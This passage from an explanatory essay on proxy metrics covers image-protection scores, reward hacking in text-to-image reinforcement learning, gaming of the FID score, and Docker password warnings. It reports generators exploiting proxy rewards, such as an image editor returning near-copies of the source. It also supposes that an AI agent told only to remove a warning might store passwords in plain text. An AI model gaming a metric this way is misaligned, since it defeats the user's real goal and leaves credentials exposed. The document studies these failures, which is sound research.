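- **Perceptual degradation:** the output has artefacts, distortion or noise, beyond anything the instruction called for, that make it unusable.

The Immunization Success Rate (ISR) is the share of edits that pass this test, as judged by two multimodal models, which can process pictures as well as text. Dong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted a success only when both models independently classified the protection as successful. If the models work as intended, the ISR handles the constructed examples correctly, counting the paler witch as a failed protection and the missing badge as a successful one.

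Dong and colleagues checked the models against three human evaluators, who judged 150 edits drawn from all the methods, instruction types and image categories. The models agreed with the evaluators on the final verdict 74% of the time, and the evaluators agreed with one another 76% of the time. The researchers conclude that the ISR is a reliable and accurate stand-in for human perception.

The comparison supports the weaker claim that the models were about as consistent with people as people were with one another, but none of these figures is high. If two evaluators each independently called 70% of the edits successful, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. The 150 edits also came from all the methods, so a judge could match people well on average and still be too generous to one method, for instance by overrating the kind of noise that method leaves behind. That would distort a ranking.

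### How the rankings change

The old and new scores are consistent at the extremes but not in the middle. These are Dong and colleagues' results for InstructPix2Pix, using the instructions they had used to make the perturbations. SIFM is their own method.

| Method | PSNR (lower counts as better) | LPIPS (higher counts as better) | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFM | 14.94 | 0.450 | 83% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 16.15 | 0.380 | 75% |
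| SDS | 15.40 | 0.446 | 69% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion version | 17.83 | 0.316 | 69% |
| ACE | 17.01 | 0.426 | 68% |
| SA | 16.53 | 0.399 | 66% |
| MIST | 16.34 | 0.442 | 64% |
| EditShield | 19.04 | 0.307 | 48% |

SIFM ranks first of the eight and EditShield last on all three scores. But the encoder version of PhotoGuard ranks sixth by LPIPS and second by ISR, and MIST ranks third by LPIPS and seventh by ISR.

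Dong and colleagues cite MIST and ACE as evidence for the new metric, because MIST has the higher LPIPS and ACE the higher ISR. The example is weak because the test set had 100 pictures, so the difference in ISR is only four edits and could easily be chance.

On a third editor, HQ-Edit, the researchers tested each perturbation again with five new instructions per picture, because a real attacker would not use the protector's instruction. The average PSNR fell for all eight methods, which would normally mean better protection. But the ISR also fell, by between 22 and 43 percentage points, which means worse protection. The PSNR probably fell because the new instructions produced larger or more varied edits, so the outputs differed more from the reference whether or not the protection worked.

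Gu and colleagues made a second comparison, using 500 pictures and two different judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. On Stable Diffusion 3, MIST had the third-highest LPIPS of ten methods but the lowest ISR, 56%. AdvDM had almost the same LPIPS, 0.539 against 0.525, but an ISR of 84%. That 28-point gap is too large to put down to chance, but it may reflect the test rather than MIST itself. Dong and colleagues had left MIST out of their own Stable Diffusion 3 experiment because it was incompatible with that editor's architecture, so Gu and colleagues presumably had to adapt it.

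If MIST is excluded, LPIPS and ISR rank the other nine methods in nearly the same order, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. SPIN, Gu and colleagues' own method, had the best value on every resemblance score and also the highest ISR, at 90% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% on InstructPix2Pix. SPIN is designed to push a prediction of the finished edit as far as possible from a reference edit, which is the kind of target that Dong and colleagues criticise. Optimising that distance can evidently protect images, perhaps because an output that moves far enough usually loses its main subject or structure. A resemblance score is therefore informative when averaged over many pictures, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether one particular picture is safe, as the green hat example showed at a PSNR of 11.60.

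### The new score is also a proxy

The real goal is that nobody can make a usable unwanted edit. The ISR is based on two multimodal models' assessments of a sample of edits, so it is also a proxy metric, though a closer one. Requiring both models to agree removes errors that only one makes, but not errors they share, which are plausible because both are versions of Gemini.

A larger problem is that neither Dong and colleagues' results nor Gu and colleagues' comparisons include a baseline ISR for unprotected pictures. Editors sometimes fail even without protection, and the ISR counts every such failure as a success for the protection. An editor that fails on one instruction in five would give an unprotected picture an ISR of about 20%.

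Gu and colleagues' figures suggest that the baseline could be high. On Stable Diffusion 3, EditShield had a PSNR of 19.88 and an LPIPS of 0.318, close to the 20.78 and 0.280 for random perturbations, but its ISR was 60%. Either EditShield does damage that the resemblance scores don't measure, or the judges would also find fault with many edits of pictures that had no real protection. If the baseline were 50%, EditShield would have stopped only a fifth of the edits that would otherwise have succeeded. Not knowing the baseline also makes it hard to interpret an odd result for MIST, whose ISR rose from 56% to 66% on instructions that its perturbations were not made for, while its PSNR and LPIPS got worse. The new instructions may have been harder for the editor.

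Rates from different papers are also hard to compare. EditShield's ISR on InstructPix2Pix was 48% in Dong and colleagues' test and 77% in Gu and colleagues', with nearly the same limit on the perturbation. The pictures, instructions, judges and number of optimisation steps all differed between the two tests.

Dong and colleagues introduced the ISR in the same paper as SIFM, which ranks first on it. This is common in machine learning and doesn't make the metric wrong. SIFM also had the best PSNR and LPIPS in all three main tests with the original instructions, so its lead in those tests doesn't depend on the choice of metric. But SIFM and the ISR were built around the same idea. SIFM has one component meant to cause semantic mismatch and another meant to cause degradation, and these are the two conditions the ISR counts.

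They also used the ISR to tune SIFM. On Stable Diffusion 3, they tried seven values of λ, the setting that balances SIFM's two components. The ISR ranged from 70% to 79%, while the PSNR ranged only from 15.76 to 15.85. They chose the value that gave 79%, which is also their main result, so they appear to have tuned λ on the test pictures. With 100 pictures, a rate in this range has a standard error of about four points, and the highest of seven such rates is likely to be partly luck. This is regressional failure on a small scale, and it means SIFM's true lead on that editor over the best competing method, which scored 70%, is probably smaller than nine points.

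Gu and colleagues' use of other judges is a useful check on the ISR. The check is incomplete because three of Gu's co-authors, Jie Zhang, Shiguang Shan and Xilin Chen, also worked on the paper that introduced the ISR.

### Competing proposals

Wang and colleagues had already criticised PSNR in 2024, as well as SSIM, a related score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. They recommended LPIPS as a more robust way to compare the two edits. LPIPS compares a network's internal responses, which depend less on exact pixel values, so it should be less easily misled by a change of brightness or colour. But it still compares the output with a single reference edit, so it can be high for a protection that failed, as the witch example shows.

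The recommendation also suited their own method, FaceLock. In their tests, PhotoGuard had the better (lower) PSNR, 15.44 against FaceLock's 17.11, but FaceLock had the highest LPIPS, 0.436 against 0.403. FaceLock's perturbations are designed to increase the difference between a pretrained network's responses to two pictures, a measure very similar to LPIPS. A high LPIPS is therefore weaker evidence for FaceLock than for a method that did not optimise a similar measure.

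The choice of score reflects a disagreement about what protection is for. FaceLock lets the edit go ahead and tries to make the person unrecognisable in the result. In one example, the editor added sunglasses as instructed but also turned an elderly man into a young woman. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because nobody could use the picture against the man. It would probably be a failure under Dong and colleagues' definition, because the output is a clean picture that follows the instruction. Wang and colleagues' aim seems closer to what most owners of a portrait want, but it makes no sense for a landscape or a painting, while the ISR can be applied to both.

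Wang and colleagues measured recognisability with a face-recognition model that scores the similarity between the original and the edited face, where lower is better. The average fell from 0.833 without protection to 0.315 with FaceLock. But FaceLock uses the same recognition model to create its perturbations, so a low score may not mean the person is hard to recognise. In one example from an earlier design, the similarity fell to 0.273, but the edited picture still looked like the same person. Wang and colleagues responded by adding the network-based difference to the optimisation. A separate recognition model would have been a better test of the finished method.

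### Choosing a metric by how well it separates pictures

Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, studied a related threat, in which someone trains an image generator on photographs of a person and then uses it to make new pictures of them. To choose a metric, they generated 16 images for each of 50 people from unprotected photographs and another 16 from protected ones, then tested how well each of six metrics distinguished the two groups.

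The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each metric plots the share of images from unprotected photographs that a threshold identifies correctly against the share from protected photographs that it lets through by mistake. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen image from the first group scores higher than one from the second. It is 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one. Two measures of image quality, CLIP-IQAC and LIQE, had the largest areas. They don't need a reference picture, so they avoid the flaw that affects PSNR and LPIPS.

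The procedure assumes, as Li and colleagues state, that the protection usually works. If it doesn't, the top-ranked metric is only the best at detecting whether someone added a perturbation. For example, if every protected output had a faint texture, a metric could use it to separate protected from unprotected outputs perfectly, even if every image were a convincing fake.

Li and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test. Attackers can weaken a perturbation by compressing or resizing the photographs first, and a good metric should then move back towards its value for unprotected photographs. Both metrics did, but most of the images still counted as protected under the threshold calculated for LIQE, so they used CLIP-IQAC to calculate their success rate. This shows that CLIP-IQAC follows the strength of the perturbation's effect, but people would have to look at the images to determine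 at what point the fake stops being usable.

### Calibrating for damage that the generator causes

Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared seven defences against eight deepfake generators, which either alter features of a face, such as age or hair, or put one person's face on another's body. They argue that no single score is enough, because scores for resemblance and for identity measure different things. For example, with the generator DiffAE, a defence called Latent Attack had the highest LPIPS, 0.460, but hardly affected the person's identity. NullSwap had an LPIPS of only 0.035 but the strongest effect on identity of the seven defences.

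Their identity measure corrects for a problem much like the ISR's missing baseline. A generator usually distorts a face somewhat even when nobody has protected the picture, and a simple identity score can credit that distortion to the defence. Write x for the original picture, x′ for the protected one, G for the generator and L for the distance between two faces according to a recognition model. The calibrated identity ratio (CIDR) is

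CIDR = 1 − L(x, G(x)) / L(x, G(x′)),

with negative values set to zero. If the generator alone moves the face by 0.3 and the protected picture's output is 0.6 from the original, the CIDR is 0.5. If both distances are 0.3, the defence added nothing and the CIDR is zero. On DiffAE it was 0.50 for NullSwap and 0.01 for Latent Attack.

The usual identity score, which compares the protected output with the unprotected output, ranked Latent Attack above a defence called SCOL. Baek and colleagues found that Latent Attack's score came mainly from artefacts in the background, while the face stayed largely the same. CIDR ranked SCOL higher because it compares both outputs with the original person, instead of treating the unprotected output as the correct answer.

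CIDR still depends on a recognition model, whose output may differ from a person's judgement of the same face, and it covers only one kind of harm. A defence that ruins the picture but leaves the face recognisable would earn little or no credit under CIDR. Baek and colleagues therefore also report an image quality score that needs no reference. They keep mean squared error and LPIPS to measure whether the generator failed to make the requested change, though both still compare the output with a single reference edit.

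## Image generators trained to raise a score

Image immunisation optimises one picture at a time. Developers of text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt, often train the model itself to raise a score called a reward.

### How reinforcement learning tunes a generator

A text-to-image model first learns from a large collection of captioned pictures. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and repeats these steps many times:

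1. The training program gives the model a prompt, such as "a photo of a cow".
2. The model generates a group of different images for that prompt.
3. A reward model scores each finished image.
4. The program compares each score with a baseline, often the group's average. If three images score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, and the differences, called advantages, are −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights so that images like the third become more likely and images like the first become less likely.

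As in Gans's example, a rising reward means a falling loss.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a version that rewards only the finished image, not the intermediate steps of generation, so one score covers the whole picture. If the highest-scoring image shows a five-legged cow in front of a beautiful sunset, the update makes both the sunset and the fifth leg more likely.

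Three kinds of reward are common:

- Aesthetic rewards predict how attractive an image looks. One example, Aesthetic Score, applies a small neural network to the image's CLIP embedding.
- Human-preference rewards predict which images people would choose. The Human Preference Score (HPS) and PickScore are versions of CLIP that researchers trained further on records of people's choices.
- Prompt-consistency rewards check whether the image matches the prompt. Grounding DINO, an object detector, can check whether the requested objects are there, while a reward called ORM uses a multimodal model to judge the match directly.

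All of these are proxy metrics. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in this setting as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. By that definition, only human ratings can show whether it has happened, but many studies use other models as judges.

### What each reward produced

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on different rewards and compared the results. The rewards were HPS alone, Grounding DINO alone, ORM alone, and HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers scored the images on eight metrics throughout. They ran the experiment on two versions of Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

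Each reward mostly improved the scores that resembled it. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for prompt consistency. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the reverse. PickScore and two broader metrics showed no consistent rise under any reward. The HPS run also became unstable, and its metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

The HPS reward led to images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the Grounding DINO and ORM rewards led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. *Flash-DMD* (2025) reports that one earlier system trained with ImageReward produced overexposed images resembling oil paintings, and that another trained with PickScore produced overly smooth images.

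Structural artefacts appeared under all four of Hong and colleagues' reward settings. The generators drew bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had identified artefacts in only one. A useful reward should score the clean image higher. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

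| Reward | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 62 | 7 | 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 13 | 143 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 14 | 149 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 94 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 118 | 0 | 0.42 |

The rewards fail in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so training on them does little to discourage artefacts. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. HPS's accuracy was close to chance. Aesthetic Score favoured the flawed image in 58% of the 202 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance, so training on it could encourage artefacts.

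The results do not show that training created most of the artefacts. Hong and colleagues also tested the generators on the WISE benchmark, in which the model GPT-4o rates each image's consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The smaller generator's realism rating rose with every reward, from 0.355 before training to between 0.410 and 0.481. Training had failed to remove a weakness that was probably there already. There is stronger evidence of harm for the larger generator, whose realism rating fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with HPS and 0.517 with Grounding DINO, although it rose to 0.580 with ORM.

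### Combining rewards

A generator that exploits one reward may lose points on another, so combining rewards should help. When Grounding DINO was added to HPS, training was steadier and both scores kept rising moderately. On the smaller generator, the combination also raised the realism rating to 0.481, from 0.452 with HPS alone. T2I-R1, an existing training recipe that combines four rewards, reached 0.495.

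These gains are small because the combined rewards share a weakness. The images still had oversaturated colours and distorted objects. A second reward helps when it penalises flaws that the first does not, but neither HPS nor Grounding DINO reliably penalises an extra arm.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward for this specific fault. ArtifactReward shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model, and asks whether it contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of the answer "no", relative to the two possible answers:

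score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.3, the image scores 0.67.

The researchers used about 200 labelled images to improve the question they asked Qwen, without retraining the model. Starting from a simple wording, a program collected the images that Qwen misjudged, had a language model suggest why the wording had failed, and produced revised versions. It kept the versions that best predicted the labels and repeated the process. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

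ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 0.80. This figure may be too high, because the researchers do not say whether they kept the test pairs separate from the images they used to improve the question.

Adding ArtifactReward to training raised the WISE realism rating in every setting:

| Training reward | Smaller generator | With ArtifactReward | Larger generator | With ArtifactReward |
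|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

The aesthetic rating usually fell, for example from 0.612 to 0.547 for HPS on the smaller generator. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports similar gains on EvalAlign, another benchmark that uses a model as judge. On the smaller generator, the EvalAlign faithfulness score for HPS rose from 0.757 to 0.930. Gains on a third benchmark were smaller, and a few of its scores fell slightly.

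No people rated the trained generators' images in these comparisons. GPT-4o is a different model from Qwen, so its ratings are some evidence that the images really improved. But both models could miss the same faults.

### Can a generator exploit the added reward?

ArtifactReward is also a proxy metric, and it ranked 39 of the 202 pairs the wrong way round. If those mistakes follow a pattern, reinforcement learning can exploit it. The instruction to ignore artistic styles is one possible weakness, since a generator might learn to draw cartoons in which a distorted hand passes as a stylistic choice. It might also learn to leave out hands. These exploits are hypothetical, and the rise in GPT-4o's ratings suggests that they did not dominate in Hong and colleagues' training, though longer training could give a different result.

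*Trust Your Critic* (2026) describes an image editor trained with a reward that combined execution (whether the editor had made the requested change) with consistency (whether the result still matched the source picture). The editor learned to return near-copies of the source, which scored highly for consistency but did not carry out the request. The researchers changed the reward, and execution partly improved, but the results then didn't match the source closely enough. The researchers revised the formula again to reward both execution and consistency.

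Another approach is to keep updating the reward model during training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) does this with an adversarial reward, which it trains against the generator's own images. A fault that earns a high score early on can then stop earning one, although the updated reward model may have new weaknesses.

### What FID measures

Unlike the rewards above, which score one image at a time, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores a whole set of images, and a lower score is better. It has long been the standard metric for image generators, particularly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

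To calculate it, researchers usually generate 50,000 images and pass them through Inception-v3, an older image-recognition network that converts each one into 2,048 numbers called features. They do the same with real images. For each set they then calculate the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

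FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the network produced only one feature, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Real images with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 would be at a distance of 2 from generated images with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.

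FID misses many faults. In the one-feature case, suppose the real values form a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A generator that produced only 8s and 12s, in equal numbers, would have the same mean and standard deviation, and so a perfect distance of zero. A few grotesque images among 50,000 would hardly change the score, and neither would any fault that does not affect Inception's features. A generator that copied all the real images would also score zero.

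FID has even ranked generated images above real ones. Measured against ImageNet's training set, 50,000 photographs from its separate validation set have an FID of 1.68. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that several recent generators have lower, and therefore better, scores, although people can still easily tell their images from photographs.

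### Optimising FID directly

For years, researchers used FID to choose between generators but rarely trained generators to improve it. A reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually processes about a thousand at most. Yang and colleagues solved this by keeping running averages of the features over many recent steps and calculating each update from the current images alone. They applied the method to generators that other researchers had already trained.

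To check the results, they measured the same kind of distance with six networks, including Inception and CLIP. They divided each distance by the one for real validation photographs and averaged the six ratios, so that the validation photographs score exactly 1. These are the results for the largest generator in each of three families after training on FID alone:

| Generator | FID before | FID after | Six-network ratio before | Six-network ratio after |
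|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 8.39 | 6.01 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

All three finished with the same FID, less than half that of real photographs, but their six-network ratios ranged from 4.86 to 10.18. For JiT-H, FID improved while the six-network ratio got worse. This may be partly because the new training also reduced the number of steps JiT-H used to build each image from 50 to one.

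A score can also get worse while the images improve. When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller generator, pMF-B, on the distance computed with a newer network called SigLIP, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71, but its six-network ratio improved from 13.70 to 5.85. They also found that training on newer networks gave objects better structure than training on FID did.

A stress test on pMF-B used a learning rate 100 times the usual one to improve scores based on Inception. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, while the six-network ratio rose to 50.66. The images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

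Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the weakness more cleanly in *AdvFD*. They left pMF-B unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower FID. The pattern made the images visibly noisy but cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Their search closely resembles the search for a protective perturbation in image immunisation, except that here visibly worse images scored better.

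They found the same problem during ordinary training of JiT-B, a small version of JiT. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance measured with Inception fell by 29.4%, while the distance measured with CLIP rose by 8.5%. They call this Fréchet hacking.

### What human ratings showed

Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images without knowing where they came from, and collected 2,929 valid votes. The voters preferred the newly trained generators to the originals in all three families. But they preferred real photographs to the best generator, pMF-H, even though that version of pMF-H had a better FID (0.77) than the photographs.

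The study is weaker evidence about training on FID alone, because the generators that people rated had been trained on distances from three networks: Inception, SigLIP and MAE. The votes show that optimising this kind of distance can produce real improvements, but not how optimising FID alone affects human ratings. In their own visual comparison, Yang and colleagues considered the pMF-B generator trained on FID alone better than the original, but not necessarily better than rival generators with an FID of 1.0 to 1.5. Gao, Zhou and colleagues collected no human ratings.

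Gao, Zhou and colleagues address this by adding a comparison network that changes during training. It repeatedly adjusts its features to make real and generated images easier to tell apart, and the generator is then trained to reduce the difference. On JiT-B, the average ratio for three networks not used in training was 6.03, down from 8.45 when training used fixed networks alone.

The comparison network could also exploit its own objective, because doubling every feature quadruples the distance without revealing any new difference between the images. When the researchers did not prevent this, the features grew enormously, the images deteriorated and FID rose to 10.69. They prevented it by rescaling the features so that those of real images always had a standard spread.

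Researchers have also turned FID into a reward for reinforcement learning, which requires a separate score for each image. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) calculates how FID changes when one image is left out of the set, and combines the result with HPS and a CLIP score. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) estimates how FID would change if images like the one being scored became slightly more common. The same image can therefore receive a lower reward once the generator produces too many like it. This should discourage repetition, but it does not prevent faults that Inception's features miss.

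### An earlier case: recovering prompts with CLIP

A search can exploit a scorer even when nobody trains the generator. Prompt inversion starts with a generated image and tries to find a prompt that would produce similar ones. Testing each candidate prompt by generating images is slow, so researchers often look for the text whose CLIP embedding best matches the image's.

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) compared four search methods of this kind, one of them in two versions, in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They started from 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion and generated ten images from each. For comparison, they also used BLIP-2, which writes a caption, and PRISM, in which a multimodal model repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing the images the prompt produces.

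Every search method achieved its objective. Its prompts scored higher on CLIP similarity to the images than those from BLIP-2 or PRISM, and even higher than the original prompts. But most were unreadable. For a picture of a goblin covered in branches, one method returned a string that included "greener", "cohen" and "mirrowickedcriticalrole". BLIP-2 described the same picture as a green troll in a tree with a smiley face.

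PRISM's prompts were the closest in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.440, compared with 0.397 for BLIP-2 and 0.355 for the best search method. PRISM also produced the most similar images, with an FID of 262, compared with 270 for BLIP-2 and 280 for PEZ, the best search method on that measure. These values are high mainly because each set contained very few images, and even rerunning the original prompts gave an FID of 210. PEZ and BLIP-2 were almost equal on a related distance that is more reliable for small sets, so a garbled prompt could still produce a fairly similar picture.

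The original prompt is by definition a correct answer, so a prompt that beats it on CLIP similarity has gone beyond what the score can usefully measure. This is probably due to extremal failure, since CLIP learned from pictures with ordinary captions and the search methods tried strings of fragments that rarely appear in captions. Williams and colleagues warned that their rankings might not hold for newer generators, because the study used only a few models.

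## A login command that stops warning but still exposes the password

Developers use Docker to package software and run it on different machines. The command `docker login` signs a user in to a registry, a server that stores these packages. One way to supply the password is with the `--password` flag (`-p` for short), an option typed after the command's name. Docker then warns that this method is insecure.

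The number of warnings stands in for the user's real goal, which is that no unauthorised reader obtains the password.

### Where a password can leak

Linux users type commands into a shell, usually Bash, which keeps a history so that they can recall earlier commands. According to GNU's *Bash History Facilities*, Bash remembers the last 500 commands by default, and its history file is `.bash_history` in the user's home directory. Bash records each command before replacing variables with their values, so if a user types `$PW` in place of a password, the history contains only `$PW`. Other users of the machine normally cannot open the history file, but anyone who breaks into the account or finds a backup can read it, possibly months later.

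Linux also lists running programs, including the full command line that started each one. By default, every user of the machine can read these entries, according to the manual page *proc(5)*, although an administrator can hide them. *CWE-214*, in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, covers this exposure. Its examples include products that let local users read passwords with `ps`, the command that prints the process list.

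An entry in the process list disappears when its program ends, usually within seconds for a login, but other programs run longer. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) records a flaw that left access keys and tokens readable in the process list for as long as a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) stayed open.

Scripts and logs can also contain a password. A password typed into a script, which is a file of commands, is copied with it, for example into a shared code repository. Programs write logs as they run, and MITRE's *CWE-532* covers secrets in these files, which often give attackers an easier way to get them. It cites a password found in a software build log. Bash can produce such a log itself when a developer debugging a script enters `set -x`, which makes Bash print each command with variables replaced by their values. The output will then include the password even if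 the script contains only the variable `$PW`.

Finally, the login command may save the password. Docker can use a credential store, such as the operating system's keychain. Without one, it writes the credentials to `config.json` in base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters. For a user called foo with the password tulip, the username and password become `Zm9vOnR1bGlw`. Anyone can reverse this, because base64 has no key. MITRE's *CWE-261* says that base64 does not adequately protect a password.

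### Four ways to log in

The following example is constructed. The user is again foo, the password is tulip, and a file called `pw.txt`, which only foo can read, contains the password. Foo can log in with any of these commands:

- A: `docker login -u foo -p tulip`
- B: `PW=$(< pw.txt)` and then `docker login -u foo -p "$PW"`
- C: `echo tulip | docker login -u foo --password-stdin`
- D: `docker login -u foo --password-stdin < pw.txt`

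A puts the password after the flag. B copies the password from the file into a variable and puts the variable after the flag. C and D use standard input, which lets a program receive data from a file or another program. In C the data comes from `echo`, which prints the text it is given, and in D it comes from the file.

The example assumes that foo types the commands at a Bash prompt with the default history settings, that every user can read the process list, and that `echo` is Bash's built-in version, which does not put its text in the process list. Foo created `pw.txt` in a text editor, so creating the file did not put the password in the history. The table counts only the warning about the password flag.

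| Command | Warnings | Password in history | Password in process list | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| B | 1 | No | Yes | 1 |
| C | 0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| D | 0 | No | No | 0 |

These values follow from the documented behaviour of Bash, Linux and Docker:

- With A, Bash saves the line as typed, and Linux lists `docker login -u foo -p tulip` while the login runs.
- With B, the history contains `$PW`, but Bash substitutes the password before it starts Docker, so the process list shows the same line as for A.
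- With C, the history contains `echo tulip`. The process list shows Docker's command line, which ends in `--password-stdin`.
- With D, the history contains the name of the file, and the process list shows the same Docker command as for C.

By warning count, C is as good as D and better than B, but it still leaves the password in the history. A user who switches from A to C removes the only warning but just one of the two exposures. A user who switches from B to C also removes the warning, but only moves the exposure from the process list to the history.

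Docker cannot fix this by checking its input more carefully. It receives the same password through standard input in both C and D, and nothing in that input shows whether somebody typed the password or a file supplied it. In C, the leak happens in Bash, before Docker reads anything.

Docker states that standard input "prevents the password from ending up in the shell's history, or log-files". That is true of Docker's accompanying example, which reads the password from a file, but not of command C. Command C is easy to write. In a 2025 commit message (a note attached to a code change), a Docker maintainer piped the dummy password "supersecret" into the login command in the same way, though only to demonstrate error messages.

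A small change makes C much safer. In a proposal for Docker, contributor octo (2025) describes the usual method in automated builds, which is to `echo` a variable into `--password-stdin`. Under the assumptions above, this keeps the password out of both the history and the process list. The command differs from C only in the text after `echo`, and Docker receives only the output of `echo`, not that text.

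### When the assumptions change

The exposure count also leaves out who can read the password in each place and for how long. B shows the password to every user of the machine for a few seconds. C keeps it in a file that other users normally cannot open, but it may stay there for months. B is probably better on a laptop with one user, but C may be better on a server with hundreds of users, where someone could run a program that constantly records the process list.

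The results differ again in automated systems, because build systems and AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) often pass a whole line to a new shell as `bash -c '...'`. Such a shell normally keeps no history, but its command line appears in the process list. If the line is C, the process list shows `echo tulip`. A, B and C therefore each leave one exposure, all in the process list, and D leaves none. The warning counts are still 1, 1, 0 and 0, so they miss the exposure from C, which is the type the warning was meant to catch.

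Whether D keeps the password hidden depends on how the file was created. If foo had created it by typing `echo tulip > pw.txt`, the password would have been in the shell history before the login began. D can also fail without showing the warning. If the file is empty, Docker stops with an error and logs nobody in.

### The copy that Docker keeps

All four commands store the password the same way after a successful login. If a credential store is configured, Docker passes the password to it. Otherwise, Docker saves the password in `config.json` with base64 encoding, so even D leaves a readable copy.

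Docker prints a separate warning about this file, however the user supplied the password. On a machine without a credential store, commands A to D produce 2, 2, 1 and 1 warnings and leave 3, 2, 2 and 1 exposures, counting the file. By warning count, C still looks as safe as D and safer than B, although it leaves one more exposure than D and as many as B.

The second warning tells the user to configure a credential helper "to remove this warning". A helper is a program that saves and retrieves credentials for Docker, and a good one uses the operating system's protected keychain. But Docker works with any program or script that follows its protocol. A short script that saved every password in a plain text file would remove the warning but leave the passwords readable. Nobody is likely to do this deliberately, but a developer or an AI agent told only to remove the warning could do it and still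 have followed the instruction.

### What the warning is good for

The warning works well for the narrower purpose its author intended. Andersen introduced it in the code change *login* and gave only one reason: every user can read command lines through the process list. In the table above, the warning column matches the process-list column exactly. The mismatch appears only when someone uses the warning to measure all the ways a password can leak, for which it was a poor metric from the start.

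Docker's code prints the warning if the flag supplies a password that is not empty. Docker's *release notes* (2026) describe one later exception, added in version 29.6.0 in June. If the user types `--password -`, Docker reads the password from standard input, so there is no password on Docker's command line and no warning. But a user can still type `echo tulip` in front of the command, with the same result as in C.

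A warning is therefore good evidence of a real exposure, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety. Of the four commands, the two that produce a warning leave 1.5 exposures on average, and the two that don't leave 0.5. The warning's advice to use `--password-stdin` is also sound if the password comes from a protected source. Woodruff followed this practice in *ci*, a change to a project's automated build script that moved a registry credential from the command line to standard input. Woodruff called the risk marginal, which is reasonable for a build machine that nobody else uses.

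It can also be reasonable to leave the warning in place. octo points out that tokens used in automated builds are often short-lived, so a stolen one may soon be worthless. octo considered a setting to suppress the warning. This would spare users a message about a risk they had accepted, but the warning count would fall to zero without any change in how they handled the password. octo instead proposed a new flag that would read the password from a named environment variable, a value the system passes to a program at startup. This would keep the password off the command line, although MITRE warns that other processes can sometimes read environment variables too.

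People who log in by hand have simpler options. If they type `docker login -u foo`, Docker prompts for the password, which then doesn't appear in the shell history or the process list. For Docker Hub, the company's own registry, Docker by default shows a code that the user enters in a web browser, so no password is typed at the shell. These methods also produce zero warnings, so the warning count cannot show that they are better than C.

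### A password redacted in one place and left in another

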